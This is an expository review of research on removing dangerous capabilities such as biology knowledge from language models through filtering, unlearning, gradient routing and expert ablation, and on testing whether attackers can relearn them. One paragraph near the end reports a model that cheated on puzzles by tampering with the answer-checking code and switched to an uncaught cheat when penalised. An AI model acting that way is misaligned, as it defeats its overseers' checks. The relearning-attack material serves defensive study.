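Ratios within a study are safer to compare, provided that they use the same comparison model. RMU made relearning easier than document filtering did in Rathi and Radford's experiment, but harder in Glarou and Jaggi's. These results are compatible because Rathi and Radford used RMU instead of filtering, while Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model already trained on filtered data. The strictness of the filter also matters. Glarou and Jaggi's filter removed 99% of the medical documents in a test sample, along with many harmless ones, so token filtering had less room to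 improve on it.

### Whether earlier is better

Filtering works better when it starts early. When Rathi and Radford began masking medical tokens only after the first 40% of pretraining, the filter was about ten times less effective. The models had already learned from the medical text, and masking the rest did not remove that knowledge.

The best time to teach a model safe behaviour is less clear. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They used only safe text until they added harmful text rewritten to explain the dangers, along with examples of refusing harmful requests. For some models, they also marked harmful passages with a warning tag. They introduced the additions at the start, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never.

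With ordinary text generation, the models that received the additions from 20% or 60% onward usually complied with the fewest harmful requests. Among models tested right after pretraining, the one trained only on safe text complied most often. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, starting the additions at 20% gave the best results.

Starting from the beginning worked best when the model generated text differently, by drafting several continuations and discarding those that the model predicted were likely to lead to the warning tag. This is probably because the model needed long training to connect the tag reliably with harmful content. Even with this method, models that started 20% or 60% of the way through training better resisted prompts that the researchers had optimised to break their safeguards.

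Starting earlier also meant training a model on more of the added text, which could have confounded the comparison. But more of this text did not consistently make models safer, so the amount alone cannot explain the results. Glarou and Jaggi cite the study as evidence that earlier interventions generally make models more robust to later fine-tuning, which oversimplifies its findings.

The study measured whether the model was willing to help with harmful requests, not whether it had the knowledge to help. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this distinction may explain why filtering has worked better against scientific knowledge than against toxic language. To give useful advice about a pathogen, a model needs precise facts that come from a small share of its training documents, but it can be abusive or compliant without them.

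Glarou and Jaggi tested the timing of suppression when the target is knowledge. They filtered the data from the beginning in every case and varied only the point at which gradient ascent began. When it began later, they took ascent steps more often to keep the total number the same. They also adjusted the step size so that the models did about equally well on general text. The table shows relearning effort relative to filtering alone, and its last column gives the increase in loss on biology questions over an unfiltered model.

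| Weights | Start of suppression | Relearning cost | Harm to biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0% | 3.05× | 1.01 |
| 113 million | 20% | 3.01× | 0.90 |
| 113 million | 60% | 3.67× | 1.18 |
| 224 million | 0% | 4.07× | 0.73 |
| 224 million | 20% | 6.11× | 0.72 |
| 224 million | 60% | 6.78× | 0.96 |
| 521 million | 0% | 13.53× | 0.70 |
| 521 million | 60% | 16.01× | 1.02 |

Starting at 60% made relearning hardest at every model size but also harmed biology the most. In the largest model tested, starting immediately made relearning about 85% as hard and harmed biology much less. It also harmed general knowledge slightly less than starting at 60% did, whereas in the smallest model it harmed general knowledge slightly more.

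Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a young network has not yet separated medicine from related subjects, so suppressing medicine also disrupts features that the other subjects need. Larger models may separate them sooner. This would explain why starting early does less harm as models grow. It doesn't fit the biology results well, because even in the smallest model, starting at 0% harmed biology less than starting at 60%.

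It is also unclear why late suppression lasts longer. In the smallest model, suppressing from the beginning as often as in the late-start version gave a relearning cost of only 2.77×, so more frequent steps are not the reason. But Glarou and Jaggi had to make each step weaker when they started from the beginning, to protect general performance. A late start concentrates stronger suppression near the end of pretraining, which may matter more than how developed the model is when suppression begins.

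Starting earlier is therefore better for withholding text, but not as a general rule for active suppression or safety training. For suppression, whether it happens during or after pretraining matters more than how early in pretraining it starts. In the 521-million-weight model, starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining increased the training needed for relearning 16-fold, while gradient ascent on the finished model increased it by only 6%.

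### Training a new model from an unlearned one

A developer who discovers a dangerous capability after pretraining can still train a new model that never acquires it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) does this without filtering the original data. The researchers first use an ordinary unlearning method to make a model behave as though it lacks the capability. They then use this model as the teacher for a student that starts from random weights, training the student on text to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. This procedure is called distillation.

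The student learns to imitate the teacher's apparent lack of the capability, but it receives none of the weights in which the capability may remain. Fine-tuning restores the capability much less easily in the student than in the teacher. The student is therefore closer than the teacher to a model that never had the capability.

For this to work, the teacher's probabilities must not reveal the knowledge. Suppose a harmless sentence gives the location of one of a company's two laboratories, and the location of the other is secret. A teacher that has learned both locations may also give the secret one a high probability, and the student could then learn it from text that never mentions it. Filtering the text used for distillation would not prevent this, so the unlearning has to change the teacher's predictions.

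The drawback is that training a model from scratch takes a lot of compute. To reduce this, the researchers developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The student starts as a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights, rather than from random weights. They then distill the teacher into it until the student regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance in the retained domain, or has gone once through the pretraining data.

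The noise damages both target and retained knowledge, but the teacher's outputs contain only the retained knowledge, so distillation should restore only that. More noise leaves less of the hidden capability for an attacker to recover, but it also leaves more damage to repair. In the language experiments, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with the amount of noise, while in arithmetic it rose faster at first. The method achieved about half of the robustness of data filtering with around 30% of the computation needed to train from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues note that these experiments used models of at most 500 million weights and attacks of at most 500 steps, so how well the method would work on a large model is uncertain.

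If a developer knows before pretraining what to exclude, filtering takes much less compute than distillation. O'Brien and colleagues' filter added less than 1% to the compute for a training run that they needed anyway, whereas distillation adds a second run or a large part of one. Distillation makes more sense when the capability is discovered later, or when the developer already plans to distil the model into a smaller one for release.

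## Confining a capability to a removable part

A developer can also choose, before training, where in the network a capability will form. Training then concentrates the target knowledge in a part set aside for it, and the developer deletes that part at the end. The rest of the network learns little about the target domain, so this method combines suppression during training with ablation afterwards. The developer knows in advance where most of the knowledge will be, whereas ordinary unlearning starts after the knowledge has spread through the network.

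Cloud and colleagues introduced this approach, called gradient routing, in 2024. Each piece of training text has a label that determines which weights the text can change.

### How selective gradient masking works

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the target domain, and divide the training text into target text, retained text and unlabelled text. SGTM then works as follows:

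1. On target text, the model makes its predictions with all its weights, but training changes only the reserved ones.
2. On retained text, the software sets the reserved weights to zero, and training changes only the others.
3. On unlabelled text, the whole network runs and learns as usual.
4. When training is over, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

The second step avoids much of the damage that ablation did to Tian's genome networks, because the other weights have already learned to handle retained text with the reserved weights switched off.

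The original form of gradient routing stopped gradients from passing back through some neurons. This also distorted the updates to other weights and let some unreserved weights learn from target text. SGTM calculates all gradients normally, then discards those for the weights being protected. When Shilov and colleagues tried both methods on Wikipedia, the model trained with the older one performed about as well at the end of training as a model trained on filtered text had after a fifth of its training.

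### Why missed text tends to end up in the reserved part

A classifier always misses some target text, and a model trained on filtered data learns from the text that was missed. The third step of SGTM also lets unlabelled target text change every weight, but most of what the network learns from that text still goes into the reserved part, an effect called absorption.

The two-path network shows one way this can happen. Let *a* be the reserved path and *b* the rest of the network, and suppose that half of the target text is unlabelled and alternates with the labelled half. Labelled text changes only *a*, while unlabelled text changes both, so *a* gets two updates for every one that *b* gets. Path *a* therefore removes most of the error before *b* can learn from it. Adding layers increases its lead, because a stronger path learns faster. If both paths start with a strength of 0.01 and learn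 in very small steps, deleting *a* leaves this much of the solution in *b*:

| Layers in each path | Strength left in *b* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.03 |

With filtering, the developer discards the labelled half and trains *b* alone on the rest. Path *b* then learns the whole solution, however many layers it has. "Winner-takes-all" learning, which can leave a late-starting path idle, is useful here because the developer has chosen which path learns.

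Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and in Spanish translation. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons for Spanish, the capability to be removed. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. With up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, that share never exceeded 2%. It was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million weights.

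The researchers also checked which weights each language would change if no updates were blocked. Spanish text would mostly change the reserved weights, and English text would mostly change the others. But Spanish text would change the unreserved weights almost as much as English text would, so the size of the updates cannot fully explain why so little Spanish ended up in them. The direction of the updates may matter too.

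SGTM harms the model's English more than filtering does. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model finished training with about the same loss on English as a model trained on filtered text had reached 80% of the way through its training. SGTM is worth using only when the labels are imperfect, because if a classifier could find all the Spanish, filtering would remove the language just as well and do less harm to English.

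### Biology in Wikipedia

Spanish is an easy target because most of its words do not appear in English text. Biology overlaps much more with other subjects. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and labeled the articles with the site's own topic classifier. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science.

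The losses are easier to interpret as a compute penalty, which is how much less computation it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss. For biology, the penalty was 99% under SGTM and 95% to 96% under the filters. The table shows the penalties on other subjects and how many tokens of biology text each model needed to relearn biology.

| Method | Penalty on related sciences | Penalty on general knowledge | Tokens to relearn biology |
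|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 38% | 5% to 6% | 92 million |
| RMU | not given | not given | 13 million |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the researchers replaced the removed articles with more general text. SGTM kept more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter but ended with less biology than the weak filter. This fits the idea that SGTM absorbed some of the biology in articles on related sciences.

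Relearning took about seven times as much text after SGTM as after RMU. But SGTM was no harder to undo than strict filtering, and only slightly harder than weak filtering. That small advantage may come from SGTM's worse general performance. When the researchers stopped training the filtered models early to match SGTM's general knowledge, SGTM and weak filtering took about equally long to undo. SGTM's loss also fell faster at first in that comparison, which suggests that some of its biology knowledge was only superficially removed. The reason to prefer SGTM over filtering is therefore its tolerance of labelling errors.

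### Keeping the part for some users

The knowledge that makes a model dangerous can also make it useful, for example to vaccine researchers. A developer could in principle give trusted users the version with the reserved weights and everyone else the version without them. In the Wikipedia experiment, however, even the complete model was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%. Blocking fewer updates reduced the complete model's penalty to 30%, and deleting the reserved weights still raised it to 88%.

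Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for this purpose called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). They add a small MLP module for each target subject alongside the main MLP in every layer:

layer output = core + *m*₁ × module 1 + *m*₂ × module 2 + …

Each *m* is 1 to keep a module and 0 to remove it. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns, and the core learns only some of the time, at random. On general text, the software sometimes switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it.

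Letting the core learn from target text more often improves performance on the topics to be kept, but makes the removal less complete. In tests on children's stories, the researchers went from never letting the core learn from target text to always letting it. Performance on the kept topics rose from 0.88 to 1.04, where 1 is the performance of an ordinary model after its full training, but performance on the removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89.

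With an intermediate setting, a GRAM model with 26 million weights came close to matching a set of models trained separately on filtered text, but MaxEnt did not. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions on target text as uncertain as possible.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
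| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The scores for removed topics are high even with filtering because small models mostly learn general features of language, which every topic shares. The difference is easier to see in what the models write. Given the start of a story in which a boy hears a whirring noise outside, the model wrote about an alien when it had its alien-encounters module and about tiny robots when it didn't.

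Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again roughly matched filtering, both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. A single training run with four modules gives 16 combinations, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each. GRAM also stayed close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, although the researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

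The relearning test was mild because the researchers fine-tuned each model on only about half a million tokens per subject, regardless of the model's size. That was about a fifth of the subject's original training text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. Larger models recovered less of what they had lost, probably partly because the test used less text relative to their original training. The test does not show how GRAM would withstand the 92 million tokens it took to undo SGTM.

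A simpler method did about as well as gradient routing when every text had a correct label. The researchers trained a core model on filtered text, froze it, and then trained an adapter, a small removable set of extra weights, on each target subject. The core never learns from labelled target text, so removing the adapter returns the model to its filtered state. However, combining adapters generally made the model worse, while several GRAM modules could run together without interfering. GRAM also removed subjects more thoroughly when labels were missing. When the researchers hid half of the labels from models with 400 million weights, performance on the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either adapters or filtering.

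### Whether finished models already have removable parts

SGTM and GRAM must be used from the start of pretraining. For a model already trained without them, a developer would need to find a part that already holds the capability. Mixture-of-experts models look promising because each of their layers contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If some experts handled only biology, a developer could delete them.

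*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested this idea on Command A+, a model with 218 billion weights. The model has 128 experts and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that is always on. The researchers recorded which experts the router tended to select for three languages and three kinds of task, and picked the 16 most characteristic of each. They preregistered these six families, fixing their predictions before ablating anything.

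To count as a module, a family had to pass two tests. Ablating it had to raise the loss on its own subject more than ablating 16 random experts did. The largest rise on any other subject of the same type, language or task, also had to be at most a third as big. These are the results on text that the researchers had not used to choose the families:

| Family | Rise on its own subject | Threshold from random experts | Largest rise on another subject |
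|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Maths | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given |

Arabic, Spanish and maths passed on these figures, but only Arabic still passed once the researchers allowed for sampling error. Spanish had looked separate on another set of texts, but here it passed by just 0.002. Maths also failed when the researchers scored the model's answers instead of its loss. Ablating the maths family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on a maths test and 11 on a general one, though these figures are rough because the tests had only 25 and 80 questions.

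Arabic may stand out because its script and vocabulary differ from those of the other subjects, whereas maths and general reasoning probably share much of the same computation. A dangerous scientific capability seems more likely to resemble maths than Arabic. Salomone and colleagues tested only one model this way and did not test dangerous knowledge, but their results show that routing patterns are a poor guide to which capabilities a developer can remove without damaging others.

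### Moving knowledge into new experts

If a finished model has no suitable part, more training might create one. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this on three mixture-of-experts models with 26 billion to 35 billion weights. The method, REX, adds eight new experts to every expert layer. Each starts as a copy of an existing expert that the router uses more for target text than for general text, and REX weakens the originals. Training then follows rules like those of SGTM. Target text changes only the new experts, and general text changes only the old ones, with the new ones switched off. The router learns to send target text to the new experts.

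For biology, this took between 200 million and 300 million tokens of training. The researchers then deleted the new experts and used RMU to clean up what remained. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP-Bio questions, where guessing gives 25%. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life sciences removed.

| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
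| None | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Delete the new experts | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU alone, on the original model | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Delete the new experts, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tune | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Delete, RMU, then fine-tune | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Delete, RMU, put the experts back, fine-tune, delete again | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

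Deleting the new experts left the models with well over half of their original scores, which means that much of the knowledge was elsewhere in the models. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts from Intern-S2 had almost no effect, which shows that the new experts held some of the knowledge.

Putting the deleted experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 model raised its accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%. Jin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is stored in those experts. But before the cleanup, deleting the same experts had lowered accuracy by only 19 points. RMU may therefore have left some knowledge in the remaining weights but made it inaccessible, and the experts may also help the model use that knowledge.

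The fine-tuning results also support this. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning the reduced model returned accuracy almost exactly to its level after deletion alone, so ordinary training apparently undid the cleanup but not the deletion.

The researchers emphasise the last row. With the new experts back in place during fine-tuning, the router can send related text to them, and what they learn disappears when the developer deletes them again. This helps a developer who wants to fine-tune a model before releasing it. Someone who downloads the released model does not have those experts, so the row above is a better guide to what that person could recover, even without any biology text. The researchers did not fine-tune the reduced models on biology, so it is unknown how much training they would need to relearn it.

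REX also removed a good deal of harmless biology knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the Intern-S2 model treated with REX scored 68.2% on the biology and health questions in MMLU, compared with 85.8% for the model treated with RMU alone. On other subjects, the two models' scores differed by only one point.

### Capabilities that are hard to label

All three methods have been tested on models much smaller than the leading ones, or against something easier than a determined attempt at relearning. Size may help, since leakage fell as SGTM models grew and GRAM kept pace with filtering up to 5 billion weights. It is less clear that size would help when subjects overlap. SGTM on Wikipedia and REX on biology both did most of their unintended damage to neighbouring sciences. A virology module that contains what someone needs to make a virus more dangerous will probably also contain much of what a vaccine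 researcher needs.

A capability that combines harmless knowledge is even harder to confine. For example, a dangerous plan might require ordinary chemistry, some engineering and the ability to reason through many steps. No particular body of text teaches the whole plan, so a classifier has nothing to label, and filtering and gradient routing have nothing to separate. None of these experiments tested such a case. Shilov and colleagues also expect SGTM to be as vulnerable as filtering when a user supplies the missing facts in a prompt.

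Labelling a model's behaviour rather than a text's topic might cover some of these cases. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied gradient routing to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The model, which had 8 billion weights, could solve number puzzles honestly or cheat by tampering with the code that checked its answers. A monitor recognised only one way of cheating. When the researchers penalised the cheating it caught, the model learned to cheat in another way on about 26% of attempts. When they instead let the attempts it caught change only a removable adapter, and then deleted the adapter, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. The monitor still had to catch some of the cheating during training, so this approach could not isolate a capability that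 a model first displays after its release.

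## What slow relearning proves

A developer who says that a model has lost a capability could mean that the model does not show it, that the weights no longer contain it, or that the model would be slow to learn it again. One of these claims can be true while another is false. A model's weights may contain an answer that the model never gives, and a capable model may quickly learn a subject that was not in its training data. Relearning speed measures only how fast a model learns, though researchers often treat it as evidence of what the weights contain.

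*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines what it means for weights to contain a fact by imagining that the fact had been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and the developer had trained the model on that date and then made the model unlearn it. If unlearning removes the fact completely, nobody can tell from the final weights which date was true. In information theory, this means that the mutual information between the weights and the date is zero. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

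### Retraining on some facts and asking about others

Deeb and Roger object that a count of relearning steps cannot show whether the model recovered a hidden fact or learned it afresh. Their own test works differently:

1. Collect facts that do not help anyone guess one another, and make the model unlearn all of them.
2. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four-fifths of the facts.
3. Ask it about the remaining fifth.

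The fine-tuning contains no information about the last fifth, so if the model answers those questions better than a guesser would, the information must still have been in its weights. Each dataset had 628 facts for fine-tuning and 157 for the test, and most experiments used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. The researchers tried RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on target text with ordinary training on retained text. They measured:

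recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after retraining

For facts the model learned in pretraining, such as the years of twentieth-century events, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method that largely preserved other knowledge. Guessing inflates this figure somewhat, but most of the knowledge had still survived. If the original model scored 65% on four-choice questions, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, or about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing. Even when the researchers made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, retraining brought back much of the model's knowledge of the years.

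Retraining on some facts could restore others if unlearning blocks a route that they share. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) supports this explanation. It measured how accessible the removed knowledge still was in unlearned models before any retraining. Among models treated with the same method, accessibility predicted how much knowledge each would recover (with a correlation of 0.45 or 0.71, depending on the version of the measure), but not which facts would return.

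Deeb and Roger got different results for randomly generated birthdays, which they had to teach the model by fine-tuning. At first, retraining seemed to recover these too, but some names in the data appeared more than once with different birthdays. After they corrected this, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. A recovery rate below 35% means that accuracy was also below 35%, and a model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers, both fairly simple methods, therefore appear to have removed most of the information.

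Failing to recover facts is weaker evidence than recovering them, because an unlearning method might hide each fact separately. To see whether the test could detect such hiding, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the target birthdays but was 82% on the others, so the unlearning had hidden particular people's birthdays. Retraining raised accuracy on the target birthdays to 83%. Evidently, facts learned in fine-tuning can also come back if unlearning doesn't change the layers that hold them.

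### Whether knowledge from pretraining is harder to remove

The model learned the birthdays at a different time from the other facts, but the birthdays were also arbitrary and unconnected to anything else it had learned, which may have made them easier to remove.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, made a closer comparison using two models that handle both images and text. They paired real faces and landmarks with invented people and landmarks, which they taught the models by fine-tuning. With the same unlearning settings, performance on the invented items collapsed during the first pass through the data but declined much more slowly on the real ones. However, the real items still differed from the invented ones in how much else the models knew about them. The experiment also measured how quickly the models stopped showing the knowledge, so it doesn't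 show how easily that knowledge would return.

A difference is to be expected. A developer can remove fine-tuned knowledge without affecting the rest by going back to the copy saved before fine-tuning. No such copy exists for one subject learned in pretraining, because the model learned everything else at the same time. Chew and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about how knowledge overlaps, forgetting something from pretraining must damage other knowledge. This is consistent with Feng and colleagues' finding that models kept more of their knowledge about music if some of it had been in their pretraining data.

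A better experiment would be to teach two models the same invented facts, scattered through the pretraining data for one and added by fine-tuning for the other, and then try to remove them from both. Until someone does this, success at removing fine-tuned facts is poor evidence that a method can remove a capability learned in pretraining.

### Removing information does not guarantee slow relearning

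Even complete removal of a capability would not determine how fast a model can relearn it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that has one weight, *a*. Its input *x* is 1 or −1, its output is *ax*, and the right answer is *x*. When *a* is 0, the output is always 0 and gives no information about the answer. The loss is ½(*a* − 1)², so its slope at *a* = 0 is −1, and one step of gradient descent with step size 1 moves *a* to 1, which makes every output correct.

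In another of their models, the information remains but barely affects relearning. The model's output is its only weight, θ, which starts at 0. It trains on 100 examples, one at a time. The right answer is 0 for the 99 harmless examples and *y* for the harmful one, where *y* is either 1 or −1. With a step size of 0.1, the harmful example adds 0.1*y* to the weight, and every harmless example after it shrinks the weight by a tenth. An attacker then trains on the harmful example alone, with the same step size, until the loss ½(θ − *y*)² is at most 0.01.

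| Harmful example | Weight after training | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| Seen last | 0.1*y* | 18 |
| Seen first | about 0.000003*y* | 19 |
| Never seen | 0 | 19 |

The sign of the weight reveals *y* whether the model saw the harmful example first or last, so the weights hold the same information in both cases. Yet a model that saw the example first takes as long to relearn it as a model that never saw it takes to learn it. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone. The difference in relearning time here is only one step, and it can't be larger while both step sizes are equal, because a single exposure saves at most the one step of learning it provided. In a real network, rounding or noise might also destroy such a small trace.

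The effect was larger in a small BERT model that Rosati and colleagues had trained to sort news articles into four categories. They used unlearning to suppress two of the categories, then counted the updates needed to restore them. The unlearned model needed 252 updates on average, while a pretrained model without the news training needed 75. If slow relearning meant that little information was left, the unlearned model would have to contain less information about the categories than a model that had never been trained on them. The comparison is imperfect because the model without the news training scored only 34% on the two retained categories, while the unlearned model scored 96%. But the result agrees with the artificial-grammar experiment, in which relearning deleted rules could take longer than learning them from scratch.

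Many different settings of a network's weights can produce exactly the same outputs but make it learn at different speeds. In one BERT model that had undergone unlearning, changing the weights without changing the outputs cut the relearning time from 280 updates to 25. The outputs contained the same information before and after the change, so that information cannot explain the difference in speed.

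This raises a doubt about the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured in their filtered model. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on questions from WMDP-Bio, then tested them on 100 others. They also tested the filtered model after changing its weights in a way that left its outputs the same.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
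|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, after the change | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models disappeared on the training questions and shrank from about 15 points to 6 on new questions. An opposite change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues call the original resistance an artefact of how the weights happened to represent the model.

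That conclusion goes further than Rosati and colleagues' evidence. They used one benchmark, one learning rate and 293 updates, and repeated each test only three times, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned for 10,000 steps on scientific text. They also made the filtered model learn faster but compared it with an ordinary unfiltered one. If the unfiltered model can be made to learn faster too, some of the gap may return. Their result does show that what a model was taught does not by itself determine how fast it learns under one attack.

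### Why a removed feature grows back quickly

A model with two weights helps explain what ablation leaves behind. Let the output be *abx*, where *a* writes a signal, *b* reads it, and the right answer is again *x*. Setting *a* to 0 makes the output 0 whatever *b* is, but the slope of the loss with respect to *a* is then −*b*. If *b* is 1, one gradient descent step of size 1 restores the right answer. If *b* is also 0, both slopes are zero, so gradient descent changes neither weight.

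Ablating a feature usually resembles the case where *b* is 1, because it removes the signal and leaves the weights that read it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, analysed what happens next in a two-layer linear network. They blocked the direction that carried an unwanted feature and kept training with the block in place. The feature began to return along other directions at a rate given by:

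initial rate of return = strength of the remaining reading weights × usefulness of the feature

The network rebuilds the feature at a rate that does not depend on how much it has already rebuilt, so the feature starts to return immediately. The new version also appears in directions that the next layer already reads for other purposes. In a network with a residual stream, training pushes every layer before the block equally to rebuild the feature. This may be why training so quickly restored the massive activation that McClendon and colleagues had deleted.

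Fel and colleagues then repeatedly found the feature again and blocked its new direction. When they did this every 20 steps or less often, the feature came back between blocks, and each new block also removed some useful features that shared its direction. When they did it at least every 10 steps, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a feature from a network's activity) could no longer detect the feature. But the network had learned to store it in combination with others. Just after a new block, the network's accuracy was 80%, when it could have reached at most 65% without the feature.

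This hidden version grew slowly because the later layer first had to learn to read it. The experiment was a single run of a very small network, so it doesn't show how long this would take in a language model. It suggests that a developer who removes a feature should also consider the weights that read it. A model that never had the feature lacks weights trained to read it, although its weights for related subjects might work almost as well.

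### Making the weights slow to learn a subject

If information does not control learning speed, a developer could try to control the speed directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, attempt this by weakening the learning signal that target text produces in a model. They first fine-tune a disposable copy on some target text and record which MLP neurons receive larger inputs as it learns. They then train the original model so that target text gives those neurons strongly negative inputs. The same training suppresses answers on the target subject and protects other abilities.

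The method relies on the shape of the function that turns a neuron's input *u* into its output:

output = *u* / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

During training, the learning signal that reaches a neuron's incoming weights is multiplied by the slope of this curve. The slope is 0.5 when the input is 0, about −0.05 at −4 and about −0.001 at −9, so a neuron with an input of −9 passes back almost none of the signal.

On WMDP-Bio, the sealed model scored 34.1% after 125 updates on biology text, compared with 65.4% for an undefended model. But a model treated with RMU, which is not designed to slow learning, scored 34.8% in the same test. The attack used only about a million tokens, and Shilov and colleagues needed 13 million to undo RMU, so it was probably too weak to show whether a defence is durable.

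Results on invented authors varied by model. The score measured how much of the answers a model could reproduce while keeping at least 90% of its general ability. When the attacker used different facts from the defender, sealing cut a small Llama model's highest score from 50.1% to 27.9%. It made almost no difference for a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, which scored 98.4% with sealing and 98.5% without it.

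Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that learning is slower throughout an attack. In one comparison, the sealed model gained 2.0 points during the attack, while a rival method's model gained 0.8. The sealed model still ended with a lower score because it had started lower. Sealing reduced the average slope in the selected neurons by only about a quarter, and each result comes from a single run.

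RepNoise, an earlier method for resisting fine-tuning, also performed less well under a broader test. When Deeb and Roger tried many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy from the protected model as they got by fine-tuning the original.

### What a convincing test would vary

A test of durability should therefore vary the attacker's learning rate, optimiser and amount of training, and use the settings that work best for the attacker on each model. It should also vary which weights the attacker trains, because in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, training a small set of added weights recovered forgotten knowledge faster than retraining the whole model. Rosati and colleagues' results suggest that the test should also cover different versions of the weights that give the same outputs, since an attacker can switch from the released version to another.

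Chew and colleagues found that RMU beat a rival unlearning method at one learning rate and lost to it at another, so testing every defence with the same settings can make a weaker one look better. They also found that models often seemed to forget more when tested on the examples used for unlearning than on new examples of the same subject.

The comparison models, one untreated and one that never saw the target data, should both match the treated model in general ability. Researchers should also leave some of the target facts out of the attacker's training text, as in Deeb and Roger's test, so that they can distinguish recovery from new learning. This works for independent facts but doesn't work well for a skill such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

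Researchers should also test the model throughout the attack. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measures safety and general ability every 100 steps, multiplies the two and adds up the results. This penalises a defence that works by ruining the model. One defended Llama model scored 0.917 for safety over the whole attack but only 0.144 for general ability. However, a total can hide a brief point when the model is both dangerous and useful, and an attacker can stop there. Li and colleagues' measure, the highest target score among versions that keep 90% of their general ability, detects such points better.

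Testing cannot rule out a faster attack that nobody has tried. To guarantee that a capability will stay removed, a developer would need a proof that relearning takes at least a certain number of steps, but existing theory mostly gives upper limits. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), for example, derives a maximum delay from the starting loss and the curvature of the loss, assuming a simple bowl-shaped loss that large networks do not have. Rosati and colleagues also prove an upper limit on relearning time under certain conditions.
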